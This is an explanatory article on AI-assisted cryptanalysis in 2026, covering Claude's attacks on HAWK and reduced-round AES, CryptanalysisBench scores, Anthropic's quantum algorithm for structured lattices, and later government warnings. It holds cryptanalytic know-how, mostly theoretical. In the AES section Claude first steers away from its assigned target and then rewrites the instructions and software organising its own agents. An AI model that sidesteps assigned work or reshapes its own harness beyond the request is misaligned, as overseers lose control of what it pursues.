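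Most of these algorithms are galactic, and their discoverers acknowledge this. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, both ETH papers state that nobody should expect to run the algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow responds to hopes for a practical version by predicting that it will never beat the clause-learning method in today's SAT solvers. On this reading, the results matter to theorists, but nobody needs to replace a cryptographic key because of them.

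The opposing argument is that the first algorithm to cross a theoretical barrier is rarely the best one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints, but it was too slow to compete with existing software. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a much faster polynomial-time method, and methods derived from it are now standard. Similarly, Joux's 2013 algorithm for logarithms in fields of small characteristic was the fastest known for only about four months.

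Matrix multiplication is a precedent for theoretical advances that don't lead to practical tools. In the decades since Coppersmith and Winograd's work, nobody has turned methods like theirs into software that people use.

The ETH algorithms are already improving a little. *Lowered crossover points* reduced the formula size at which Anthropic's proved bound beats the best older one. This is progress toward a practical version, but the original size was so large that even a huge reduction could leave the algorithm useless in practice.

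For the curves people use today, the evidence better supports the galactic reading. The Bochum result does, however, change what we can infer from the long record of failure on elliptic curves. Many people took that record as a sign that general curves lacked any structure an attacker could use, but a subexponential attack now exists in principle. The search-and-check view also predicted that AI would not lead to better exponents for elliptic curves, yet researchers used an AI discovery to get one within days. The prediction still holds only for attacks that would be faster at some realistic size.

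The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a larger theoretical barrier that is older than ETH, has not been refuted. It is the conjecture that no deterministic algorithm solves general logic formulas of L bits in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.9) steps would refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) notes that the new algorithms do not reduce the exponent to L^(1−ε) for any fixed ε, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) refers to the hypothesis's survival in its title.

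If that hypothesis also proved false, attackers would no longer need such compact encodings, because saving a fixed power of L eventually outweighs any number of logarithmic factors. At L = 2^20, for instance, L^0.1 is only 4 while the logarithm of L is 20, but at L = 2^100, L^0.1 is 1,024 and the logarithm is only 100. Even then, an attack would threaten keys only if it became faster at a few hundred bits rather than a few trillion.

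## AI-found attacks on HAWK, reduced-round AES and other schemes

The complexity results led to attacks that nobody can run at real key sizes. Anthropic had already taken a more direct approach, asking a model called Claude Mythos Preview to attack particular schemes. The main targets were HAWK, a signature scheme from 2022, and AES cut from ten rounds to seven. In July 2026, Anthropic reported better attacks on both, neither of which endangers a system in use.

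### The lattice isomorphism problem

HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, an explanation that Claude wrote for Green, compares the secret key to a tidy description of a grid and the public key to a scrambled description of the same grid. Suppose the secret key is the pair of vectors b₁ = (2, 1) and b₂ = (1, 1), which generate every point with whole-number coordinates. The public key gives only their dot products:

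- b₁ · b₁ = 5
- b₁ · b₂ = 3
- b₂ · b₂ = 2

These numbers determine the length of any combination. The squared length of b₁ − b₂ is 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and that of 2b₂ − b₁ is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. They are also perpendicular, so they can serve as axes for the grid. Along these axes, b₁ is (2, 1) and b₂ is (1, 1), and this pair is the secret key. Swapping the axes gives (1, 2) and (1, 1), which would work just as well, because any pair with the right dot products can sign messages.

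In HAWK each coordinate is a polynomial with n coefficients, so the grid has 2n dimensions, or 1,024 for HAWK-512. The best earlier attack used BKZ and had to find shortest vectors in blocks of 452 dimensions.

### The overlooked symmetry

An automorphism moves a lattice onto itself without changing any lengths, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. HAWK's lattice has some obvious automorphisms that don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK* (2025), proved that anyone who knew a less obvious one could halve the scheme's bits of security, but they had no way to compute one from a public key.

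*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes in three steps the attack that Claude found. HAWK's polynomials use a variable ζ whose nth power is −1. Replacing ζ by −ζ changes the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which replaces ζ by 1/ζ.

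Let B be the secret key, a 2 × 2 matrix, and let τ stand for the sign change. The matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) provides the missing automorphism. An attacker can't compute V directly without knowing B, but can write equations that V must satisfy. Applying τ to V gives τ(B)⁻¹B, which is V⁻¹. HAWK's keys have determinant 1, so V does too, and inverting a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant 1 only swaps two entries and changes the signs of the others. The condition τ(V) = V⁻¹ is therefore a set of linear equations. The public key gives a second set. The whole-number solutions to both sets form a lattice with only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

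The second step is to find V. Apart from scale, the new lattice has n/2 + 1 perpendicular steps of length 1 and n/2 − 1 of length √2. Léo Ducas had published an algorithm for lattices whose perpendicular steps all have the same length. An adapted version finds the shortest vectors in the new lattice by solving shortest-vector problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a working key.

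| Version | Block size before | Block size after | Attack cost before | Attack cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small practice target that the designers supplied for attackers, and its attack estimates use a simpler measure than those for the other two. Straznickas and Weis give its starting figure as 2^62, slightly below the 2^64 in Anthropic's announcement.

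The exponents for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 fall by 28% and 37%, less than the promised half. The new exponents are upper bounds that allow for millions of calls to a shortest-vector routine. With the less conservative method that HAWK's designers used, the new estimates are about 2^81 and 2^147, close to half the original number of bits. The reduction grows with n, so the attack improves the exponent, although only for HAWK.

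Straznickas and Weis recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives the attack's expected time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. After recovering a key, the attack program signs a message with it and checks the signature with HAWK's official software, so anyone can confirm the attack. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512.

### How Claude found it, and how the designers responded

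A team of Claude agents found, developed and checked the HAWK attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The agents could use published papers, Python and the algebra program Sage. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible. A second found a way to make it work, and the first agreed after they exchanged messages.

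The agents that attacked HAWK found the symmetry by reading the literature, reasoning about the algebra and running experiments. They wrote the full key-recovery program afterwards, to check the result. This fits the search-and-check view only in part. On that view, AI should succeed against targets like HAWK, a new scheme with a small version that a computer can break. But the success should come from automatic scoring, and the agents didn't score thousands of attack variants to find the symmetry.

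Most of the attack's ingredients were already known, and Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers, who include Ducas and Pulles, knew them well. Other researchers have also reached a bound of 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, halfway between Ducas's earlier n + 1 and Claude's n/2 + 1. Cong Ling's group had presented a related method at Eurocrypt that spring. People might well have found the full attack within a few years.

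In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the schemes that had survived 18 months of evaluation. It was the only lattice scheme of the nine. In its report on the second round, NIST said that known techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK's number fields and asked for more analysis.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. Straznickas and Weis particularly thank the designers for helping to credit earlier work, a task they say is harder when AI has done much of the research. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that, after the announcement on 28 July, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. According to The Hacker News, the designers concluded that straightforward repairs would leave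 HAWK uncompetitive.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the episode as a sign of AI's promise and of how hard it is to design lasting security. Green considers the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but he finds the AES attack much less interesting.

### Seven rounds of AES

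The AES attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. Suppose a cipher encrypts each message twice, with two separate 8-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 65,536 attempts. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can instead encrypt the message under all 256 first keys, store the results in a table, and decrypt the ciphertext under all 256 second keys, looking for a match in the table. That takes 512 operations and some memory. A second known message can rule out accidental matches.

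In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean applied a more elaborate version to seven-round AES-128. The attacker first builds an enormous table of the ways the middle rounds can behave, then guesses nine bytes of key material, uses them to undo parts of the outer rounds and looks up what remains in the table. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes how Claude removed the need to guess one of the nine bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so this cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256.

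The trick depends on the field inversion inside the AES S-box. Adding an unknown key byte k and inverting sends x to 1/(x + k). Mathematicians call this a Möbius map, and such maps leave certain quantities unchanged whatever k is. The best known is the cross-ratio of four numbers:

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

For example, the cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is 3/2. It is still 3/2 when the four numbers become 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 (k = 1) or 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/7 (k = 2). Claude devised a fingerprint with the same kind of property and called it the Möbius Bridge. It is the same for all 256 values of the byte, so the attacker can look it up without guessing the byte. Other researchers have also used the cross-ratio to save time and memory in the 2013 attack.

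The new fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old one, but Claude found further optimisations to make up for this. Overall, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time. That lowers the work from about 2^99 operations to between 2^89 and 2^91. The attacker still needs the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages under one key, which would take over a million years to collect at 10^18 encryptions a second.

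Nobody can run such an attack, so its speed is partly calculated. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's code recovers a complete key only from a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real cipher, it measures individual parts of the attack and extrapolates. Green calls the result a modest constant-factor gain and doubts that the speed-up would survive once someone had worked out every detail.

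The Möbius Bridge fits Cook's distinction between mathematics and muddle, because Claude made progress by exploiting field inversion, the tidiest piece of algebra in AES.

### Persuading the model and checking its work

Claude at first reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in AES, the most-studied block cipher, and suggested a different target. The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions and software that organised its agents, telling them to look for new ideas, and found some that helped attack six-round AES.

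The researcher next suggested seven rounds. Over three days Claude produced several hundred million tokens, and the researcher sent only three substantive messages, none of which contained a technical hint. In them, the researcher told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch ciphers, and to aim for something worth publishing.

A record of Claude's reasoning released by Anthropic (2026) shows that Claude was instructed to find a new family of attacks on six-round AES, comparable in importance to differential cryptanalysis. Claude proposed and rejected several ideas before arriving at the Möbius Bridge, which improves a known family of attacks. Refining the attack took a few more days. In total, the work used about a billion tokens and again cost roughly $100,000.

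Like the HAWK attack, this one did not come from program search, which in this case could not even have timed the complete attack. The drawback was that Nasr and Carlini, who are not cryptographers by training, had to spend several hundred hours over a month checking it. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) stresses that they are responsible for the result and that Claude was their tool.

Green regards checking as the main bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. This limits how many attacks researchers can trust, but not how many an AI can find. It slows researchers more than it protects users, since recovering real keys is enough to show that an attack works.

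### LEA, Serpent and smaller gains

Anthropic's strongest result against a cipher may be its attack on LEA, which it has described only briefly. LEA is a lightweight cipher with 24 rounds, included in an international standard for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Claude's attack uses fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack was previously only theoretical and is now practical, whereas the improved AES attack is still impractical.

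The LEA attack can actually be run, so Anthropic could test it by choosing random keys and recovering them. The researchers had not yet worked out exactly how much data it needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how well it extends to 14 rounds. The full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack covers.

Claude also found a practical key-recovery attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the runner-up to AES in NIST's contest. Earlier published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions.

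The other gains, against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, were less than tenfold. Even a tenfold speed-up would cancel the protection from fewer than two of Poseidon's 65 rounds, by the rough estimate used earlier for low-degree hash functions.

### CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues fixed the targets in CryptanalysisBench in advance, so it gives a better idea of how often the model fails than a list of published attacks, which leaves out failures. Its 191 tasks are mostly entries from four NIST contests, including ciphers, hash functions, encryption schemes and signature schemes.

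In each task, an AI agent reads the scheme's code and writes an attack program. A separate computer holds the secret key and responds only to requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a message. Depending on the task, the program succeeds if it recovers a key, forges a message or finds a collision when run against new secrets. In some tasks the program must tell two cases apart. Guessing would be right half the time, so the program must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts. Agents normally had two hours to develop an attack and two tries at each task.

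The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes with no known attack, or none fast enough to run in the time allowed, along with weakened versions of most of them.

| Model | First tier, out of 49 | Second tier, any version, out of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
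| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with 16 hours | 47 | 75 |

Models had improved quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the first-tier schemes, while Sonnet 4.5 broke nine. A year earlier, *AICrypto* (2025) had found that leading models matched human experts on memorised knowledge, basic exploits and formal proofs but struggled with deep mathematical reasoning and long plans.

The second-tier figures overstate the models' ability. The models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited bugs in the supplied code, two exploited gaps in the written specifications, and only two exploited real flaws in a design. Against the hardest weakened versions, Mythos 5 found genuine attacks on about eight schemes, while most of the other models found them on one.

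Both design flaws appear to be new. The first is in SpoC, which encrypts a message and protects it from tampering. SpoC scrambles its internal state before processing a message, but skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. With two requests, one with an empty message and one with a single block, an attacker can learn enough of the state to run the scrambling backwards and recover the full 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found the same attack independently.

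The second flaw is in KINDI, a lattice encryption scheme. Usually, the receiver re-encrypts each decrypted message and rejects it if the result differs from the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this step to save time, relying on a lemma that no two ciphertexts could lead to the same key. Mythos 5 found that the lemma is false. Small changes to a ciphertext may leave the resulting key unchanged, and an attacker can recover the receiver's secret key by watching which changes the receiver accepts. Neither flaw weakens the underlying permutation or lattice problem.

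AIMer, a Korean signature scheme in the first tier, provides a test of whether models could reproduce an attack they had not read. Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko published the attack in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. It applies when someone uses the same secret with several different public settings, and takes about 33 hours with 11 settings or about one hour with 15.

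Fluri and colleagues tested six models, giving them anywhere from 11 settings to an unlimited number. Two models succeeded with 25 settings, using a way of cancelling the secret that is not in the human paper, but none succeeded with 15 or 11. The models turned the problem into linear equations each time, and none rediscovered the more powerful elimination method that the human attack depends on. This supports a limited reading of the HAWK result, in which AI is good at combining known tools but less good at inventing new ones. However, the test covered only one scheme, and the models had hours rather than a week.

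In many failures, the model identified the right weakness but handed the equations to a general SAT or lattice solver that did not finish in time. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours instead of two, it solved 57 tasks it had previously failed. It had already found the weakness in about 49 of them during the shorter run. The extra time helped little against full-strength designs, where most of the new successes again came from faulty code.

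### Attacks by outside researchers

People outside the AI companies have also found attacks with AI. Olejnik, whose method is to generate many ideas with AI and discard most of them, worked on some of these with the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Olejnik describes three failures in published lattice constructions:

- A scheme for computing on encrypted data applies a transformation that, for some permitted choices of noise, removes the noise completely. An attacker can then usually calculate the secret key from the public one. Olejnik found this on the first day of examining the paper.
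- An electronic voting protocol lets voters fabricate receipts so that nobody can force them to prove how they voted. The fabricated receipts differ statistically from real ones, so someone putting pressure on a voter could tell them apart.
- A commitment scheme, which should bind someone to a message before revealing it, allows a multiplier of zero in its verification equation. The equation then reads 0 = 0, and the same commitment fits any message.

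All three constructions failed in the parts built on top of the hard lattice problem. Finding a scheme that accidentally deletes its errors does not help an attacker solve learning with errors. But users need the whole construction to work. Specialised papers like these may have had very few careful readers.

The McEliece public-key scheme, from 1978, hides a secret error-correcting code inside a public one. While using AI to study a recent attack on such codes, Saarinen found an extension of it called HOVER. HOVER uses linear algebra to recover an algebraic structure hidden in the public key. The earlier attack had to search for this structure.

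Saarinen used HOVER to recover five secret keys from a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran in 2023 and 2024. The contest labelled each challenge with the bits of work a crude exhaustive search would take. By the deadline, nobody had solved a challenge labelled above 83. Saarinen's five had labels from 129 to 252, and the three highest took between three and seven minutes each on a laptop. The labels greatly overstate the real difficulty, and HOVER works only for particular parameters. It does not break Classic McEliece, the version of McEliece that an international standard now includes.

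Saarinen also tried to repair Simon's quantum algorithm with AI but found no version that worked. Another recent paper conjectures a quasi-polynomial-time method for decrypting McEliece messages, but Saarinen could not determine whether it applies to Classic McEliece.

Outside trials may also be scarce because AI companies restrict them. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the cryptanalysis tasks. They had access to Mythos 5 only through co-authors at Anthropic. Saarinen wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, so that researchers can test schemes without a company's permission.

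## A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, but ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, have been NIST standards since 2024. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage use ML-KEM. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on the lattice problems behind such schemes. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the results. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that would be much faster than earlier attacks on very large versions of these schemes, but vastly slower at the sizes people use.

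The main paper's title got out early. Anthropic had briefed some cryptographers, and Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title to prove that he knew it. Aaronson recounts how Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using Gemini and Fable to guess it. A hash hides a random key well, but not a phrase that someone can guess. The title refers to "module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings", and each part of that phrase matters to the result.

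### Polynomials that wrap around

The ring consists of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and the rule X^n = −1, where n is a power of two. HAWK uses the same rule. Multiplying by X moves each coefficient up one place, except the last, which moves to the front and changes sign. With n = 4, for example, 3 + X + 4X² + 5X³ becomes −5 + 3X + X² + 4X³.

In the structured version of LWE, the secret is a polynomial s with small coefficients s₀ to s₃. The public key contains a random polynomial and its product with s, with small errors added. If the random polynomial is 3 + X + 4X² + 5X³ and remainders are modulo 17, the product gives four equations:

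- 3s₀ − 5s₁ − 4s₂ − s₃ ≈ 7
- s₀ + 3s₁ − 5s₂ − 4s₃ ≈ 2
- 4s₀ + s₁ + 3s₂ − 5s₃ ≈ 12
- 5s₀ + 4s₁ + s₂ + 3s₃ ≈ 7

The secret here is 1 − X² + X³, which gives the exact values 6, 2, 13 and 7. Ordinary LWE would need 16 independent coefficients for four such equations, but these equations reuse the same four numbers.

A module lattice of rank k uses k secret polynomials and a k × k grid of public ones. The smallest version of ML-KEM has two secret polynomials with 256 coefficients each, for a total of 512 unknowns. Its 2 × 2 grid contains 1,024 numbers, compared with 262,144 for ordinary LWE with the same number of unknowns. Fast methods also reduce multiplying two such polynomials from 65,536 steps to a few thousand.

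These savings are the reason to use structured lattices. A public key takes 800 bytes in the smallest version of ML-KEM and 9,616 bytes in FrodoKEM-640, an unstructured scheme meant to be about as strong. When NIST chose the structured schemes in 2022, Aaronson asked people why they did not accept larger keys in return for a safer problem, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

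### What the structure offers an attacker

The most practical attacks on structured lattices, including sieving, essentially ignore the structure, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits. They treat the 512 unknowns as they would those of an unstructured lattice.

Quantum algorithms had already made some use of this structure. In a lattice of rank one, all the points may be multiples of a single polynomial g. A quantum computer can efficiently find a polynomial with this property, but it is usually a long one, equal to g times a unit (a polynomial with an inverse in the ring). With n = 4, for example, 1 + X + X² is a unit because multiplying it by 1 − X² + X³ gives 1. The attacker then looks for a unit to multiply the long polynomial by to make it short, and the units of these rings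 are well understood. In 2017 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski used ideas of this kind to find fairly short vectors in polynomial time. But these vectors could be up to about 2^√n times the shortest length, or 65,536 times for n = 256, which is too long to be useful against encryption.

The new algorithm goes much further, working for any fixed rank and solving some versions of structured LWE itself. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), attributes the gain to the algebraic structure but does not set out the steps. Anthropic briefed some of CIRG's members on 16 November.

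The structure of power-of-two rings may be a clue to how the new algorithm works. In such a ring, the even powers of X form a smaller ring of the same kind with half the degree. That ring contains another, and so on, so eight halvings take the degree from 256 to 1. An algorithm that used one level for each halving would have log n levels, and if its work were multiplied by n at each level, it would take n^(log n) steps, which is similar to the new running time. But other kinds of algorithm can have the same running time, so the similarity doesn't establish that this one uses the chain of rings.

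Running times of this type had appeared before. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem*, gave a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a problem that LWE can be translated into. The algorithm needs more samples than the translation can supply, so it doesn't break LWE.

### The running time and its missing constants

CIRG gives the running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

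n^(poly(k) log n)

Here n is the degree of the ring, k is the rank, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k is fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial.

CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with this algorithm. The estimate makes assumptions that favour the attacker, and CIRG first used AI models to help optimise the attack. Dropping the constants and setting n = 256 would give a far lower figure of 256⁸ (the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 256), or 2^64 operations, which large organisations can perform today on ordinary computers.

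The two figures differ so much because the missing constants are in the exponent. The same shortcut gives 2^44 with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones, and the formula's O(log n) does not distinguish between them. The formula also omits polynomial factors, and a factor of n^10 would contribute 2^80 by itself. The exponent also depends on the rank through poly(k). If that were k⁴, for example, a rank of 2 would multiply the exponent by 16 and turn 2^64 into 2^1,024.

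The table shows how much the comparison with sieving depends on the constant c in the running time for rank 2, n^(c log₂ n). By the simplest estimate, sieving takes about 2^118 steps for the smallest version of ML-KEM. The last column assumes that sieving's exponent grows in proportion to n.

| c | Operations at n = 256 | First power-of-two degree at which the new attack takes fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
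| 1 | 2^64 | 128 |
| 16 | 2^1,024 | 8,192 |
| 100 | 2^6,400 | 65,536 |
| 1,000 | 2^64,000 | 1,048,576 |

CIRG's estimate rules out the first row and implies an effective constant above 16, possibly well above. The comparison also favors the new attack, because a quantum operation takes far more resources than an ordinary one. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy, which is an understatement, since 2^1000 operations at 10^18 a second would take about 10^275 years.

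### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256

The attack's advantage grows with n, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more polynomials of the same size.

| Scheme | Degree n | Grid of public polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 × 2 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 × 3 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 × 4 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 4 × 4 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 256 | 6 × 5 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 256 | 8 × 7 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 512 | 1 × 1 |
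| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,024 | 1 × 1 |

ML-KEM's designers chose polynomials of degree 256 for convenience. The scheme delivers a 256-bit key, so one polynomial can carry one bit in each coefficient, and programmers can use the same multiplication code at every security level. The choice also helps protect against the new algorithm. At a fixed degree n, the algorithm's exponent grows like poly(k), while the exponent for sieving grows roughly in proportion to k. So unless someone improves the algorithm's dependence on the rank k, adding polynomials should slow the new attack at least as much as it slows the old ones. An attacker can't avoid this by packing four polynomials of degree 256 into one of degree 1,024, because the lattice lacks the wrap-around pattern of the larger ring.

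The signature scheme Falcon, which NIST calls FN-DSA, is worse off because it always uses a lattice of rank 2 and becomes stronger by doubling n from 512 to 1,024. Doubling n more than doubles its bits of security against sieving, but would raise the new algorithm's exponent by only 23% if that exponent grows like (log n)². The exponents are presumably enormous at both sizes, so FN-DSA is in no danger at present. But if the constants fell a long way, the larger version would offer little extra protection.

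Before the release, Aaronson had written that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After reading about the dependence on rank, he added in an update that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence (quoted in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026).

### Unstructured lattices and ordinary computers

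CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured lattice schemes, and that other findings in the collection strengthen the theory behind those schemes. That theory consists largely of reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. In 2005, for instance, Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random LWE equations would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems even in their hardest cases. This kind of reduction rules out random keys being unusually weak, but it does not prove that the hardest cases are hard, and it rarely gives useful figures for a particular key length.

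Anthropic also found no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. CIRG notes that the quantum result is separate from the slightly subexponential attacks that followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives another bound for ordinary computers, which covers module lattices of fixed rank under certain conditions on the modulus. The bound on the running time is 2^((1/2+o(1))N/ln ln N), where N is the total number of unknowns. This is similar to Han, Gao and Hu's bound for ordinary LWE.

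CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence in favor of unstructured lattices. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the models tried. Claude's attack on AES, for example, came only after a researcher insisted. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

The search-and-check view implied that AI would not improve on the exponents for unstructured LWE, and these papers are consistent with that prediction. The structured result is harder to explain on that view. Cryptographers have studied LWE over rings since 2010, much longer than they studied HAWK, and structured schemes went through years of public scrutiny in NIST's contest. No existing quantum computer could have scored candidate algorithms at a useful size, so Claude had to find this one by reasoning about its running time.

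### What the Lean proofs cover

Chen's and Simon's quantum algorithms for lattice problems both failed because of errors in the argument. Anthropic published a Lean formalisation with its four papers, which greatly reduces the risk of such errors for the statements it covers.

The Lean statements do not match the papers in every respect. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo points out that a formally correct Lean theorem need not be equivalent to every published claim, and refers to Anthropic's own document on the differences. Such differences can matter for an algorithm, because a proof that it gives the right answer is separate from a proof of how many steps it takes, and either may assume that some known subroutine works as claimed. Even a complete Lean proof of the bound n^(O(log n)) would not establish whether ML-KEM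 is safe, because the bound allows a constant of any size.

AI-written Lean code in general calls for similar care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that such code can be important evidence, but only after people have tested it in certain ways. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. Mathematicians later found a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. This is mildly encouraging, although all three would lack Lean code by chance about one time in six.

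### How cryptographers read the result

Nobody who has examined the algorithm thinks it threatens current systems. The paper calls the method galactic, according to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026). A galactic algorithm outperforms others only on problems too large to arise in practice. People disagree about what will happen next.

CIRG says it is reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and that the key question is whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real schemes. Anthropic told Reuters that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan sees no practical attack but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys, which will take weeks or months.

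The quantum algorithm would match sieving against the smallest version of ML-KEM only if its exponent fell from more than 1,000 to about 118, a factor of at least 8.5. For comparison, work on lattice sieving between 2008 and 2016 reduced sieving's exponent by 30%. The 2013 advances in discrete logarithms in small characteristic are a worrying precedent, because they soon weakened a scheme at its intended key size. But the researchers behind those advances could test each refinement on ordinary computers and set records with it. Researchers who want to improve the quantum algorithm will have to rely on analysis and very small simulations, which should slow them down, although Claude made progress under the same constraint.

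In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical. He argues that, if anything, it should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because it shows that the AI companies are testing them and that this is the best attack they found. This inference is fair if the companies have published their best attack, but it applies more to the models of November 2026 than to later ones.

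For now, the practical advice differs little. Ryan tells people who already use the standards to do nothing, since rushing to change keys or ciphers creates a greater risk of mistakes. CIRG recommends continuing to move to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less work. Even 512 point additions with Google's elliptic-curve circuit would take only about 2^30 Toffoli gates. CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and choosing the highest security level an application can support. For ML-KEM, that means increasing the rank from 2 to 4, which also makes the new attack require much more computation.

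## Undisclosed findings and the official warnings of December 2026

Anyone can study Anthropic's lattice papers and check the Lean proofs. On 2 December 2026, two days after the papers came out, US officials announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Nobody has published those findings, so outsiders can rely only on testimony. Some comes from named officials and companies, but much of the rest is inference or rumour.

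### Statements from governments and companies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the US government's secrets, made the first announcement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, the agency cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

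In a calmer statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes affordable, so people with long-lived secrets have reason to hurry even if nobody can read those secrets yet. Valsorda also points out that an attack could be "immediate" without being "widespread" if only a few organisations could pay for it.

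On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned different algorithms from the lattice papers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

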